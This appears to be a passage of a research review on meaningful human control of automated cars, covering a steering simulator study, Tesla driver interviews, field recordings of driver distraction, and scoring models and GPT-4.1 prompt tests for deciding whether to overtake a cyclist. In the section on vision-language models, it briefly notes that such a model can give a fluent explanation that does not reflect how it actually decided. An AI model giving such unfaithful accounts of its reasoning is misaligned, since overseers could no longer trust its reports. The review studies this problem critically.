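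Every automated trial included a silent failure. The automation followed a path that would take the car into the side of a motorcyclist, as if it had not detected the rider, and the car gave no alert. The participants had to steer away to prevent a crash. The experimenters had told them that the system was still in development, that it might cause collisions and that they would need to intervene. But the experimenters varied the motorcyclist's position so that participants could not learn where the failure would happen.

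In traded control, the automation gave up the steering once the driver's force on the wheel passed a low threshold. It began to take the steering back when the force had stayed below that threshold for more than a second. In shared control, the automation kept pushing towards its path, and the driver had to push harder to leave it.

George and colleagues correctly predicted four differences between the modes. The table gives their size in standard deviations.

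| Measure | Shared control compared with traded control | Size of difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction time to the failure | Faster | 1.33 | < 0.001 |
| Peak steering force | Lower | 0.57 | < 0.001 |
| Shortest time to collision | Longer | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| Takeovers per trial | More | 1.37 | < 0.001 |

Time to collision is how long the car would take to hit the motorcyclist if both kept the same speed and direction, so a longer time means a wider safety margin. Four other predictions failed. For example, the experiment gave no evidence that shared control reduced the conflict between the driver's and the automation's steering forces, or made the car's path smoother.

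The two largest differences may partly reflect the researchers' definitions, which varied between modes. They counted the driver as having reacted when the two steering forces came into conflict in shared control, but when authority was transferred in traded control. They also counted each new episode of conflict in shared control as a "takeover", although the automation never stopped steering.

Steering force and time to collision do not have this problem. They suggest that drivers sharing the wheel corrected the car more gently and left more room for the motorcyclist, though the evidence for the extra room is fairly weak.

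### Feeling in control and being in control

After each automated trial, participants rated seven statements from 1 to 10. Five came from the four properties that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues proposed for designers. They included "I felt that I had sufficient control over the automated vehicle" and "I felt that the automated vehicle understood my intentions during the driving task". George and colleagues made 15 predictions about how people's behaviour would relate to these ratings.

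Only one of the 15 predictions held. The more the driver's and the automation's steering forces opposed each other, the less the driver felt that the car had understood them (slope -0.34, p = 0.001). This link is probably not a fluke, because it would remain significant even after a strict correction for 15 tests. Without a correction, 15 independent tests would have about a 54% chance of producing at least one "significant" result at the usual 5% threshold, even if none of the predicted links existed.

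Contrary to the prediction, slower reactions to the failure went with a stronger feeling of control (slope 0.24, p = 0.014). This link would not be significant after the same correction, so it may be due to chance.

If the link is real, complacency could explain it, since people who feel in control may watch less carefully. George and colleagues think this explanation conflicts with the comparison between modes, because participants reacted faster and rated their control higher under shared control. However, their statistical model accounted for the mode, so complacency could still explain the link within each mode. They also suggest that a late reaction requires a bigger correction, which may make people feel that they are doing more. Participants gave their ratings after the trial, so narrowly avoiding hitting somebody could have raised their sense of control.

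Drivers' ratings of their own control cannot replace measurements of what they do. Most of the predicted links between ratings and behaviour did not appear, and the one involving reaction time was opposite to the prediction. An experiment with 24 people can easily miss real links, but until a larger one finds them, a manufacturer should not present drivers' satisfaction as proof that its cars are under meaningful human control.

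### Why feeling understood is not evidence of tracking

The automation in this experiment followed a prerecorded path with fixed settings, so it did not understand or adapt to the driver. George and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that designers may be able to make people feel understood by carefully adjusting the steering, without making the car intelligent or adaptive.

The study's most important lesson for the tracking condition is that the automation itself did not respond to the driver's reasons. Tracking requires the car to behave differently if the relevant people have different reasons. If a participant had wanted to stay behind a slower vehicle, the automation would still have tried to overtake it. The driver could have held the car back, so driver and car together would still have responded to the driver's wish, but only because the driver resisted the automation.

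Low steering conflict is ambiguous for a similar reason. Conflict falls when the automation steers where the driver wants to go, but also when the driver goes along with the automation. A driver who let the car hit the motorcyclist without touching the wheel would have produced no steering conflict.

The participants' comments also suggest that people judge how well a car understands them by how it feels to drive. Some felt understood when the wheel resisted little, or when the car moved across when they had intended to. Others felt misunderstood when the wheel resisted them or the car returned to its lane too early. If so, a manufacturer could improve its ratings by softening the wheel, without making the software any better at detecting motorcyclists.

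A direct test of tracking would change the driver's reasons while keeping the road the same. For instance, experimenters could tell half the drivers that they had a carsick passenger, let them enter this in the car's settings, and see whether the car took bends more gently. If it drove the same way, it would not be tracking that reason, even if the drivers felt that it understood them.

### Accepting responsibility

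Participants rated their sense of responsibility fairly high in both modes. George and colleagues infer that telling people about their responsibility was enough to make them accept it, even though the system's limitations might have prevented them from fulfilling it. If so, a short briefing may lead drivers to accept blame for failures they cannot prevent, and a carmaker can satisfy the part of the tracing condition about accepting responsibility much more easily than the part about understanding the car.

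The comments show that this sense of responsibility can weaken during a drive. One participant felt less responsible when shared control seemed to force them into a manoeuvre, and another when they were not actively steering in traded control. Monotonous stretches of road also weakened the feeling, while overtaking strengthened it. The two researchers who classified the comments agreed on only 38 of 57 factors before discussing their differences, so the comments are better treated as ideas for further research than as findings.

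George and colleagues recommend that drivers be able to intervene without effort, that cars communicate what they are about to do, and that designers allocate authority clearly. The last recommendation is difficult to reconcile with shared control. When a driver and the automation both push on the wheel, it may be unclear who decided where the car went. A carmaker could reduce this problem by recording both steering forces, as the experimenters did, so that investigators could see how each was steering before a crash.

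### How far the results apply

With shared control, participants also reported more control, a better understanding of the car, more cooperation with it, and more safety and trust. But these comparisons were exploratory, and the researchers did not correct them for the number of tests, so some may be false positives. The ratings gave no clear evidence that either mode made people feel better understood or more responsible.

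George and colleagues present the study as a trial of their method and do not claim its results hold for drivers in general. Their participants were young, came from one university community and mostly had little experience with automated cars. They could not brake, which many drivers would do first if their car veered towards a motorcyclist. Both steering systems were deliberately simple, with no audible warnings or requests to take over, so a better version of traded control might have done as well as shared control.

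The frequent failures are probably the greatest obstacle to applying the results to real cars. Participants knew that the automation might fail, and it did so in every automated trial, or about once every 100 seconds. They therefore had good reason to keep watching, whereas the NTSB was concerned that people monitor automation less well as its failures become rarer. Each person drove for only about 14 minutes in the main trials, so the experiment could not show whether sharing the wheel would keep drivers alert after months of uneventful commuting.

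## Interviews with drivers and observation of cars in use

Simulator drives are too short to show how people supervise a car once they are used to it. Owners of level 2 cars can describe how they do this, and researchers can film them on ordinary trips. The Delft group has relied mainly on interviews, while road-safety institutes have used cameras and data from the cars.

### How the Delft group coded the Tesla interviews

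In *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems*, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025) analysed interviews with users of two level 2 systems from Tesla, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Beta. Full Self-Driving Beta also turned at junctions and followed a route through city streets. Nordhoff had originally collected the interviews to study how and why automation disengages.

Nordhoff recruited 103 people through Tesla groups on sites such as Facebook, Reddit and Discord, and some participants referred others. Most recruitment took place in North America, where Full Self-Driving Beta was available, and Tesla chose its testers partly by their safety scores. The sample therefore probably has a higher proportion of enthusiasts and careful drivers than Tesla's customers as a whole. The video interviews lasted 78 minutes on average, and participants worked through the questions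 on their own screens to limit the interviewer's influence. The researchers left out four interviews in German to avoid translation errors and analysed the other 99.

For the tracking condition, the researchers asked whether four safety features (automatic emergency braking, collision warnings, blind-spot monitoring and lane departure avoidance) met the expectations of drivers and of Tesla. A program searched the transcripts for related words close together, such as "emergency" and "braking". They then judged whether the feature had worked as Tesla's website describes, and whether the driver had expressed trust or a feeling of safety. If both were true, they counted the feature as tracking both parties' expectations.

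For the tracing condition, the researchers chose the driver as the responsible person because Tesla holds the driver responsible, and they took their criteria from Tesla's instructions. Drivers met the condition if they knew they must stay alert and keep both hands on the wheel, could correct the car, and accepted responsibility for it.

### What the users reported

Blind-spot monitoring and lane departure avoidance met both parties' expectations in more than 80% of the relevant passages. A user with no peripheral vision on the right said that the blind-spot display made them less likely to merge into another car. Emergency braking and collision warnings had more mixed results. One user said the car had braked for a hazard they had not seen, but another had to take over to avoid driving over a piece of wood at highway speed. In one car, the display restarted about every three seconds, with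 a loud collision warning each time.

Some features worked as designed but made users feel unsafe. One user's car stayed in its lane but passed too close to parked vehicles. This is a tracking failure, because the car met Tesla's specification but did not respond to the driver's wish for more room.

It was not always obvious whether a feature had worked. Suryana and colleagues counted it as working as intended when one car braked hard for a vehicle turning about 200 metres ahead, but as a failure when another braked because it seemed to mistake oncoming traffic for a car entering its lane. The cases look much alike, and they recommend that future studies have a second person check such judgements.

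The table shows how many users made each point about the tracing criteria.

| Criterion | What users said | Number of users |
|---|---|---|
| Hands on the wheel | They keep both hands on it | 39 |
| Hands on the wheel | They keep one hand on it | 13 |
| Hands on the wheel | It depends on which system is on | 16 |
| Staying alert | They observe their surroundings | 17 |
| Staying alert | It depends on whether they are on a highway | 7 |
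| Staying alert | It depends on which system is on | 26 |
| Correcting the car | They are ready to steer | 19 |
| Correcting the car | They are ready to use the pedals | 10 |
| Correcting the car | It depends on which system is on | 28 |
| Responsibility | They accept it | 19 |

These figures count only people who raised a point, so we can't infer that the other 60 users drive with one hand or none.

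Users were generally more careful with Full Self-Driving Beta than with Autopilot, apparently because they trusted the Beta less. One described being "hyper aware" with the Beta but much less prepared with Autopilot. Another rested their hands under the wheel on quiet highways and jiggled it whenever Autopilot displayed a reminder.

Users supervised the less reliable system better, which is an awkward problem for designers. Suryana proposes in his thesis that operators will keep feeling responsible only if they constantly see the situation as potentially hazardous. That seems too strong, because some users relaxed with Autopilot while still saying that any crash would be their fault. But if he is right that drivers need a sense of danger to stay alert, improving the software could leave them less able to deal with the failures that remain.

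### Why the evidence is weaker for tracing

Suryana and colleagues conclude that neither system fully satisfies the requirements of meaningful human control. The interviews support this conclusion better for tracking than for tracing. Nordhoff had not designed the interviews to measure meaningful human control, and participants were never introduced to the concept, so the researchers had to use answers to other questions.

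This affects the "knowledge" criterion most. The tracing condition requires somebody to understand what the car can do, but the researchers assessed knowledge by asking whether people kept their hands on the wheel and stayed alert. A driver can do both without knowing that the car may miss debris, and a driver who knows this well may still drive with one hand. The questionnaire included more relevant questions, such as whether Autopilot makes driving autonomous, but the researchers did not use them to code tracing. They report that participants generally understood the systems' limitations, which would count in favour of tracing.

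The evidence on responsibility is also indirect. The question about it is missing from the published list, and the researchers reconstructed it from the replies of people who had read it aloud. One user accepted responsibility partly because they expected to lose in court if they blamed Autopilot. This user understood legal liability, but the tracing condition requires people to understand that others could *justifiably* blame them.

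The 2018 condition requires only one suitable person anywhere in the system's design or use, and nobody interviewed Tesla's engineers. Drivers' inattention shows that Tesla's policy of relying on the driver is a poor way to meet the condition, but it cannot show that the whole system fails it.

To study tracing, researchers could ask drivers to list situations that their car cannot handle and compare the answers with the manual. For tracking, they could ask what drivers wanted the car to do on a recent trip and whether the car would have behaved differently if they had wanted something else.

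### Feeling safe when the car does the wrong thing

The same research group had published a narrower analysis of these interviews a year earlier, *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2024). It examined whether the car had accelerated, braked, changed lanes and kept its lane as the driver wanted, but left out tracing and Tesla's expectations. Adding up its results for the four tasks gives these totals.

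| What the user expressed | Car did what the driver wanted | Car did not |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling safe | 41 | 13 |
| Feeling unsafe | 0 | 37 |
| Trust | 22 | 2 |
| Lack of trust | 1 | 9 |

In 13 of the 54 instances where users felt safe (about 24%), the car had not done what they wanted. The 2025 article reports no case of a user feeling positive about a feature that had failed, so a reader of that article alone might conclude that drivers' feelings reliably indicate tracking failures.

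The results differ at least partly because the researchers asked different questions. A car can brake later than its driver would like without departing from Tesla's description. One user sometimes had to brake for stop signs because the car did not slow down soon enough, but had never felt unsafe. Another felt very safe because they kept a foot near the accelerator, ready to override sudden braking. Both felt safe because they could correct the car, so their answers are better evidence of their confidence in themselves than of tracking.

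Some of the 13 instances are doubtful. One user was impressed when the car moved into a lane that did not look faster but turned out to be. The researchers counted this as a failure to track the driver's reasons, but the car arguably served the more distal aim of making good progress. Even without such cases, the earlier paper gives good reason not to treat a feeling of safety as proof of tracking. Drivers also can't report a failure they never noticed, such as when the car failed to detect a cyclist but happened not to hit them.

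### What driving examiners thought

*A Practitioner's View of Driver Training for Automated Driving From Driving Examiners* (Heikoop, Calvert and colleagues, 2020) reports a focus group of about two hours, held in September 2018, in which 11 Dutch driving examiners doubted that teaching people to supervise their cars would be an effective remedy. The examiners thought that nobody was responsible for making sure buyers understood their cars' assistance systems. They did not blame drivers, who often receive no instruction, and they did not consider themselves responsible for teaching learners about these systems.

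One of their examples was a driver who leaves a motorway and forgets that adaptive cruise control is on. If heavy traffic had been slowing the car, it may accelerate on the exit road. They regarded such surprises as a serious safety problem.

The driving examiners opposed making supervision a driver's main task because they monitor candidates for a living and find it demanding. They recommended abolishing SAE levels 3 and 4. But their argument applies best to level 2, since levels 3 and 4 are designed so that the driver does not have to watch the road.

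Participants in the discussion disagreed about how drivers should learn to use automation. Some favoured formal training, while others thought people could understand the automation's decisions only through repeated use. Heikoop and colleagues based their account on minutes and the lead author's recollection, and say the conclusions are their own. The discussion is therefore better evidence of a gap in responsibility for training than of how to fill it. A later Delft thesis, *Introducing ADAS Evaluation Into a Driving Exam*, developed a method for examiners to assess the safe use of driver assistance, but an exam for new drivers would not assess people who already have a licence when they buy a level 2 car.

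The Delft project also considered adapting cars and training to people's personalities. Santoni de Sio and colleagues describe a preliminary survey of 103 people, a different group from the Tesla users, in which extraverts tended to report more experience with automated driving. In an online survey of 120 people, trust was about equal across personalities, apart from a moderate correlation among some women. Neither survey involved observing anybody drive, so they provide little evidence about who would supervise a car well. The researchers planned a large simulator study, but the pandemic reduced it to two single-participant trials, in which the lead researchers tested the methods on themselves.

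### What cameras and cars recorded

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, has observed people getting used to level 2 systems. In *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, groups of 10, 10 and 9 people used Volvo's Pilot Assist for four weeks. During the last two weeks, they were more likely to take both hands off the wheel or do something distracting with their hands and eyes with Pilot Assist on than when they drove without automation. Two groups got worse over the month, while the third was often distracted from the start.

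IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* also describes a trial in which 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a 2020 Tesla for a month. The car checked their attention only by measuring force on the steering wheel. According to Malay Mail (2024), they covered more than 19,300 km with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 attention warnings, or about one every five kilometres. They responded in about three seconds on average, usually by nudging the wheel. The warnings changed what drivers did with their hands, but a nudge is poor evidence that they were watching the road, as the NTSB had concluded after the Florida crash.

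In *Evaluation of Eyes Off Road During L2 Activation on Uncontrolled Access Roadways*, researchers at Virginia Tech measured where drivers looked on roads with ordinary junctions. By every measure, drivers looked away from the road more when level 2 automation was on. They also took their hands off the wheel more. An earlier analysis by the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute found that people with previous experience of such systems were almost twice as likely to drive distracted when the automation was on.

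Automation may not have caused all of this distraction, because drivers choose when to switch it on. They might do so because the road is easy or because they already want to use their phones. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Prevalence of Drowsy & Distracted Driving While Using Partial Driving Automation* (2025) sets out a project that should help to separate these explanations. It uses recordings of more than 230 drivers, each observed for up to 18 months, and compares their behaviour with the automation on and off. It will also examine whether people switch the system on when they plan to do something distracting or are becoming drowsy. The sample is much larger than those in the month-long trials, which had 29 and 14 people, and the cars are newer. The foundation notes that earlier studies mostly tested the first versions of level 2 systems, before makers improved driver monitoring.

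Some evidence suggests that better monitoring helps. A report published by VDA, the German car industry's association, found that people using hands-off level 2 systems watched the road at least as well as people using hands-on ones. They also took no longer to intervene, provided that the car monitored their eyes. The industry has an interest in this result, and the comparison leaves out driving without automation, so it doesn't contradict the American studies. But it suggests that the position of a driver's hands is a poor measure of attention, which is another reason to doubt the Delft study's hands-on-wheel criterion.

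Steering design may matter too. In a survey of owners, IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) found that owners were more willing to steer in difficult situations if their cars let them share the steering. This agrees with the Delft simulator experiment, although the owners were only saying what they would do.

### Where drivers' accounts and recordings disagree

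Several Tesla users said that automation made them more attentive because they no longer had to make small steering corrections and could look further ahead or check all their mirrors. The field studies found that drivers were, on average, less attentive with automation.

Even on a Virginia Tech measure that counted mirror checks and all other driving-related glances as attention to the road, drivers looked away more with the automation on. The Tesla users may really have been unusually attentive, since Tesla had selected many of them for their safety scores. They may also have remembered the trips on which they used their spare attention well and forgotten the others. Comparing each driver's answers with recordings of the same trips would help to test both explanations.

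Interviews and observation agree better about habituation. One Tesla user admitted to no longer paying full attention on familiar roads, and the IIHS trials found more distraction as people got used to the system. In interviews, drivers can also explain why they looked away, which cameras cannot record. A driver might glance at the scenery because they are bored, trust the car or judge that the road ahead is clear.

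### Whether a car should track intentions or behaviour

Santoni de Sio and colleagues report preliminary results in which drivers' intentions did not always match their behaviour, but they give no figures. They ask why automated systems should have to meet the tracking condition if human drivers do not.

The mismatch is plausible. According to Autobody News' *1 in 4 Drivers Admit Risky Behaviors in AAA Report*, 93% of American drivers in one survey acknowledged the dangers of distracted driving, but 27% said they had sent a text or email while driving in the previous 30 days. Since only 7% did not acknowledge the dangers, at least 20% must have acknowledged them and still texted or emailed. The survey concerns driving in general, and believing that something is dangerous is not the same as intending not to do it, but the two are surely related.

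Drivers' inconsistency does not excuse a car's failure to respond to their reasons, because the tracking condition applies to the driver and car together, and one can make up for the other's lapses. If a driver means to watch the road but picks up her phone, a car that detects this and warns her helps her act on her own reason.

It is less clear what the car should do when a driver's words and actions suggest different preferences. A car that learned only from her behaviour would treat her bad habits as reasons. If she often followed lorries too closely, it would learn to do the same, even if she wanted a safe gap. But stated intentions can also mislead, because people may tell an interviewer what they think they ought to say. The experts at Calvert and Zgonnikov's workshop worried that some people drive one way for the exam and less safely once they have a licence. A driver may also change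 her mind for a good reason. For example, she may abandon her usual gentle style because her passenger is ill.

The tracking condition requires a system to respond to both reasons and facts, which suggests treating a driver's considered intention as a reason and her behaviour mainly as a fact that bears on it. Suppose she agrees to supervise a level 2 car but keeps looking at her phone. Her intention to supervise is a reason for the car to call her attention back to the road, and her behaviour is a fact that should make the car rely on her less, for instance by slowing down or ending automated mode.

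A driver's behaviour can also be evidence that her intention has changed. If she has chosen a gentle driving style but presses the accelerator on every trip, the car could offer her a different setting once parked. It should not offer her a shorter gap behind lorries, whatever she says or does, because the reasons of the people around her count too.

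## Computer models that test whether a vehicle responds to reasons

Computer models come close to the direct test of tracking that the steering experiment lacked, because researchers can change what a person wants while keeping the road the same. Researchers at Delft have mostly used one everyday scene, in which a car comes up behind a slow cyclist on a two-way road and would have to cross a solid line illegally to pass with enough room. The later versions are based on a video of a Tesla that stayed behind a cyclist for a long time although the opposite lane was empty.

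Three people have reasons that bear on what the car should do:

- The driver wants to arrive on time.
- The cyclist wants plenty of room, and doesn't want a car close behind for long.
- The lawmaker wants vehicles to keep to their lanes, for everybody's safety.

Staying behind satisfies the lawmaker but delays the driver and eventually bothers the cyclist. Squeezing past inside the lane suits the driver and the lawmaker but not the cyclist. Crossing the line suits everyone except the lawmaker. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's two-rule algorithm would keep the car behind the cyclist until the line ended, because the law is the most distal reason that applies.

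### A simulated car that learns to overtake

An early attempt to put the scene into equations came from Calvert and Mecacci (2020), in *A Conceptual Control System Description of Cooperative and Automated Driving*. They simulated a level 4 car that meets the same cyclist 200 times and learns from each encounter. They defined its degree of control as a sum:

Meaningful human control = tracking + tracing

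The tracking score is the sum of a safety score and a journey score. The safety score rises with the car's distance from the cyclist and from the centre line, and falls with its speed. The journey score is high if the car passes quickly and stays near its preferred speed of 12 metres per second. The tracing score is knowledge multiplied by capacity. Knowledge starts at 0.4 and rises towards 1 with every encounter, while capacity falls as the share of encounters that went badly rises.

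The car overtakes when this condition holds:

2 × knowledge × capacity × safety > journey score

Suppose knowledge times capacity is 0.8 and the journey score is 0.8. The car then needs a safety score above 0.5 to overtake. Once waiting has reduced the journey score to 0.4, a safety score above 0.25 is enough. The simulated car therefore becomes less careful as it waits, as an impatient driver might. A car with less experience needs a higher safety score, which seems sensible.

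The cyclist rides at 4 metres per second and weaves from side to side, partly at random. The car has a minute to overtake and cannot stop overtaking once it has begun. If the cyclist weaves into the car's path, the program records a bad experience and makes the car leave slightly more room in future. Over the 200 encounters, bad experiences became rarer, the car overtook sooner, and its score for meaningful human control rose.

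Part of that rise was inevitable, because the knowledge score goes up with every encounter, whatever happens. What Calvert and Mecacci call tracing measures the car's practice and track record, and no person in the model learns anything. They also assumed that the driver or the designers were aware of their responsibility, and left that half of the tracing condition out of the equations.

They describe the decision to add tracking and tracing as arbitrary, with no evidence for or against it. But there is a theoretical reason against it, because the 2018 account treats both conditions as necessary, and a sum lets a high score on one make up for a low score on the other. A car that scored 1.8 for tracking and 0.1 for tracing would get a higher total than one that scored 1.0 and 0.8, even though hardly anybody understood it or accepted responsibility for it. Taking the lower of two scores, as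 the evaluation cascade does, would avoid this.

The safety equation as printed also cannot have produced the published results. It adds the logarithms of two ratios, each a gap in metres divided by the car's speed, and divides the total by 5. The lane leaves only 1.2 metres of free space, so at any speed high enough to overtake, both ratios are well below 1 and both logarithms are negative. The model then sets safety to zero, and the car never overtakes. The program presumably used other units. With a gap of 60 centimetres on each side, entered as 60, and a speed of 12, the score would be a reasonable 0.64.

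The model's largest omission is the lawmaker, because Calvert and Mecacci excluded laws and social norms for their "immense complexity". The centre line is therefore only a hazard to stay away from. The model can weigh speed against safety but cannot represent the conflict with the law that makes the scene difficult. Calvert and Mecacci present it as a demonstration and warn against reading much into its numbers. The model is still a useful starting point, because anyone who wants to improve on it has to say whose reasons count, how to measure them and what to do when they conflict.

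### What specialists said about the cyclist

Suryana and colleagues gathered some of this missing material by interviewing 18 specialists in automated driving, out of 35 people invited. The sessions were planned to last 45 to 60 minutes. Participants worked through the questions on their own screens while the interviewer mostly listened. After the general questions about manoeuvres, the participants watched a clip of the cyclist scene. The passenger had an important meeting and would be on time only if the car kept its speed. The cyclist was riding at half that speed, and the opposite lane was empty.

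The specialists then predicted what would happen next and gave their reasons. Those who expected the car to stay behind mostly cited the law and safety. Five expected the driver to take the wheel and overtake. Some also volunteered an opinion about what *should* happen. The article identifies six who thought the car should overtake and only one, the group's specialist in automated vehicle law, who thought it should stay behind.

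Their explanations show why it is hard to attach one fixed action to each reason. One specialist saw safety as a reason to stay behind because of the risks of overtaking, while another saw it as a reason to pass because of the disrupted traffic behind. The lawmaker's reason was also hard to tie to one action. One specialist expected the car to pass because, they said, a driver in the UK may legally overtake a cyclist travelling below 10 mph.

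The guidelines that Suryana and colleagues drew from the answers put safety first and make obeying the law the default. A car may deviate from the law, within tight limits, if strict obedience would defeat legitimate aims such as comfort or efficiency and deviating is fully safe.

In his 2026 dissertation, Suryana refines the order of priorities. The safety of vulnerable road users comes first. General traffic safety and compliance with the law are important but conditional, and aims such as efficiency count only if safety does not suffer. In the cyclist scene, this order favours crossing into the empty lane over squeezing past the cyclist.

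The guidelines are plausible, but the evidence for them is weaker than it may seem. The questions analysed in the article asked for predictions, so the six-to-one split covers only people who volunteered an opinion. The article also follows Veluwenkamp in defining reasons as normative, but a prediction about an impatient driver is mainly evidence of a motivating reason.

### A score for each trajectory

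To compare the possible ways of dealing with the cyclist, Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, gave each planned trajectory *T* a score:

S(T) = B(w) × Σᵢ wᵢ Σ_b α_ib F_ib(T)

Here F_ib measures, from 0 to 1, how well the trajectory serves reason *b* of person *i*, averaged over the whole manoeuvre. The weight α_ib is how much that reason matters to that person, and wᵢ is how much the person matters in the decision. B is a penalty for unequal treatment, which is 1 if everybody has the same weight and 0 if anybody has none.

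In the published demonstration, each person has a single reason, so the score is a weighted average of three numbers, multiplied by B. The table applies the formula to invented scores for the driver, cyclist and lawmaker. The last three columns show the result when all the weights are equal, when the lawmaker's weight is 0.6, and when it is 0.8, with the remaining weight split equally between the driver and cyclist.

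| Trajectory | Lawmaker | Driver | Cyclist | Equal weights (B = 1) | Lawmaker 0.6 (B = 0.404) | Lawmaker 0.8 (B = 0.129) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.633 | 0.315 | **0.114** |
| Pass with a small gap | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.800 | **0.339** | 0.112 |
| Pass with a large gap | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 | **0.833** | 0.315 | 0.095 |

With equal weights, for example, staying behind scores (1.0 + 0.4 + 0.5) ÷ 3 = 0.633, and the car gives the cyclist plenty of room instead. It stays behind when the lawmaker has a weight of 0.8. At weights in between, it squeezes past, which breaks the law a little and also frightens the cyclist, so an average can select a compromise that none of the three people would defend.

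Calculating the penalty B for weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 starts with their root-mean-square difference from equal weights, which is 0.189. Dividing this by 0.577, a constant for three people, gives 0.327. The smallest weight is 0.6 of an equal share, so B = (1 − 0.327) × 0.6 = 0.404. The paper reports 0.487 for the same weights, which is the result without the division by 0.577.

Suryana and colleagues introduced B to stop a car from ignoring anyone, but it does little to prevent that. B depends on the weights and not on the trajectory, so for any given weights it multiplies every trajectory's score by the same number and cannot change which scores highest. The exception is a weight of exactly zero, which makes every trajectory score zero. A designer could give the cyclist a weight of 0.01, and the car would still choose whichever trajectory suited the other two.

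### What the constants decide

In the published simulation, the cyclist rides at 5 km/h on a road with a 30 km/h limit and no oncoming traffic. The car can stay behind or pass with a small, medium or large gap. With equal weights, passing with the smallest gap scored highest and staying behind scored lowest. Suryana and colleagues say the framework is not an endorsement of breaking the law, and that no trajectory is best under all weights. Small changes in the weights can abruptly switch the chosen trajectory.

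The result fits badly with the specialists' view that safety comes first, and the scoring functions probably help to explain it. The lawmaker's score falls by about 18% for each metre the car is over the line, and the driver's score falls at the same rate for each second the driver waits beyond the limit of their patience. The researchers set both constants to 0.2, so a metre over the line counts as much as a second of impatience. When the car is 3.5 metres over the line, a full lane's width, the lawmaker's score at that moment is 0.50, the same as the driver's score after waiting 3.5 seconds too long.

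They used the same constant for the cyclist's safety. If the cyclist needed two metres of clearance, a car that touched the cyclist would still score 0.67 for safety at that moment. Averaging over the whole manoeuvre reduces the penalty further. A rule that first excluded every trajectory below a minimum clearance and then compared the rest would be closer to what the specialists said.

Writing the constants down at least lets others criticise them. Suryana and colleagues suggest that regulators could use such scores when they approve a vehicle, without seeing the maker's source code. An analyst could also work backwards from a car's choice to the weights that would justify it. If a car kept squeezing past cyclists, for instance, a regulator could ask its maker to defend the weights its behaviour implied. The researchers acknowledge that their framework offers no principled way to set weights,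 and that police officers may see compliance with the law as a yes-or-no question.

### A supervisor for the planner

The scoring framework extends an earlier one from the same group for determining when a car should reconsider its behaviour. A supervisory layer runs alongside the car's ordinary motion planner and continually checks how well the current behaviour fits people's reasons. If the score drops below 0.7, the system generates alternative trajectories and can then use the formula to choose among them. In Suryana's dissertation, the underlying controller uses model predictive control, which repeatedly plans a short stretch of driving and carries out the first part. The supervisor adjusts this controller's behaviour, so engineers don't have to design a new one.

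In the cyclist scene, the score starts high because the car is in its lane and nobody has waited long. It then falls as the driver and the cyclist lose patience, while the lawmaker's score stays at 1. If the supervisor averages the three current scores with equal weights, and the driver and cyclist lose patience at the same time, the average drops below 0.7 once their scores drop below 0.55. With a constant of 0.2, this takes about three seconds. With a threshold of 0.6 instead of 0.7, it would take almost five. The threshold therefore affects how soon breaking the law becomes an option for the car, so somebody has to justify the threshold as well as the weights.

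Unlike the automation in the steering experiment, the supervised car responds to reasons, at least in simulation. But it responds to formulas that stand in for the driver and the cyclist. Unless the car could detect that a driver was enjoying the view, its formula would still treat that driver as impatient after the usual amount of time.

### Stating reasons to a vision-language model

Scoring works best when a planner produces several trajectories to compare. Some newer systems instead use a vision-language model to recommend an action, without intermediate steps that engineers can inspect. Such a model can also give a fluent explanation that doesn't reflect how it made the decision. *CARE-Drive*, published in February 2026, therefore tests whether the model's decision changes when the prompt includes human reasons.

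The researchers gave three OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and its smaller mini and nano versions, a simulated view from the dashboard and a written description of the scene. The cyclist was riding at 13 km/h, ten metres ahead of the car, which had been following for 24 seconds. Each model had to choose between staying behind and overtaking. In half of the comparison, the prompt also contained the 13 categories of reasons from the specialist interviews, written as a policy of putting the avoidance of physical harm first and weighing the other reasons against each other.

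The researchers also varied how the models were to reason, asking for a direct answer, step-by-step reasoning, or a comparison of the benefits and risks of each option. The table shows how often each model chose to overtake in 30 runs with no other traffic on the road.

| Prompt | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons, any style of reasoning | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reasons, direct answer | 20 | 15 | 0 |
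| Reasons, step by step | 30 | 28 | 8 |
| Reasons, options compared | 30 | 25 | 11 |

The effect was large. Without the reasons, every model stayed behind in every run, and with them GPT-4.1 overtook in up to 30 of 30 runs. The paper's discussion says that it does not claim a causal relationship between reasons and decisions, although its abstract suggests one. This caution seems partly misplaced. The researchers added the reasons to the prompt and changed nothing else, so the addition did change the decisions. They could not establish whether the model used the reasons as its explanations described.

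It is also unclear which part of the text mattered. The researchers always included all 13 reasons together, so they cannot say whether the driver's punctuality, the cyclist's comfort or something else changed the result. The policy also allowed the model to weigh legality against other aims, and this permission alone might have changed the result. A stronger test would remove one person's reasons at a time, or state that the lawmaker allows no exceptions, and check that the car goes back to staying behind.

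### Which facts moved the decision

The researchers then kept the reasons in the prompt and changed the facts. They added an oncoming car and asked GPT-4.1 to compare the options. They varied how soon a collision with that car would occur, whether another vehicle was waiting behind, whether the passenger was in a hurry, how long the car had followed the cyclist, and whether GPT-4.1 had to keep its explanation short. They ran each of the 120 combinations 30 times, for a total of 3,600 decisions. A statistical model fitted to these decisions gives the following probabilities of overtaking.

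| Situation | Predicted probability of overtaking |
|---|---|
| Starting point: 1.7 seconds to collision, nobody behind, no hurry, 12 seconds of following, explanation of any length | 12.4% |
| 8.5 seconds to collision | 74.3% |
| Vehicle waiting behind | 34.9% |
| Passenger in a hurry | 5.6% |
| 24 seconds of following | 11.9% |
| Short explanation | 0.2% |

Each row differs from the starting point in one way. The 12.4% is less alarming than it looks, because the fitted model is only approximate and the observed rate was close to zero when a collision was 1.7 seconds away.

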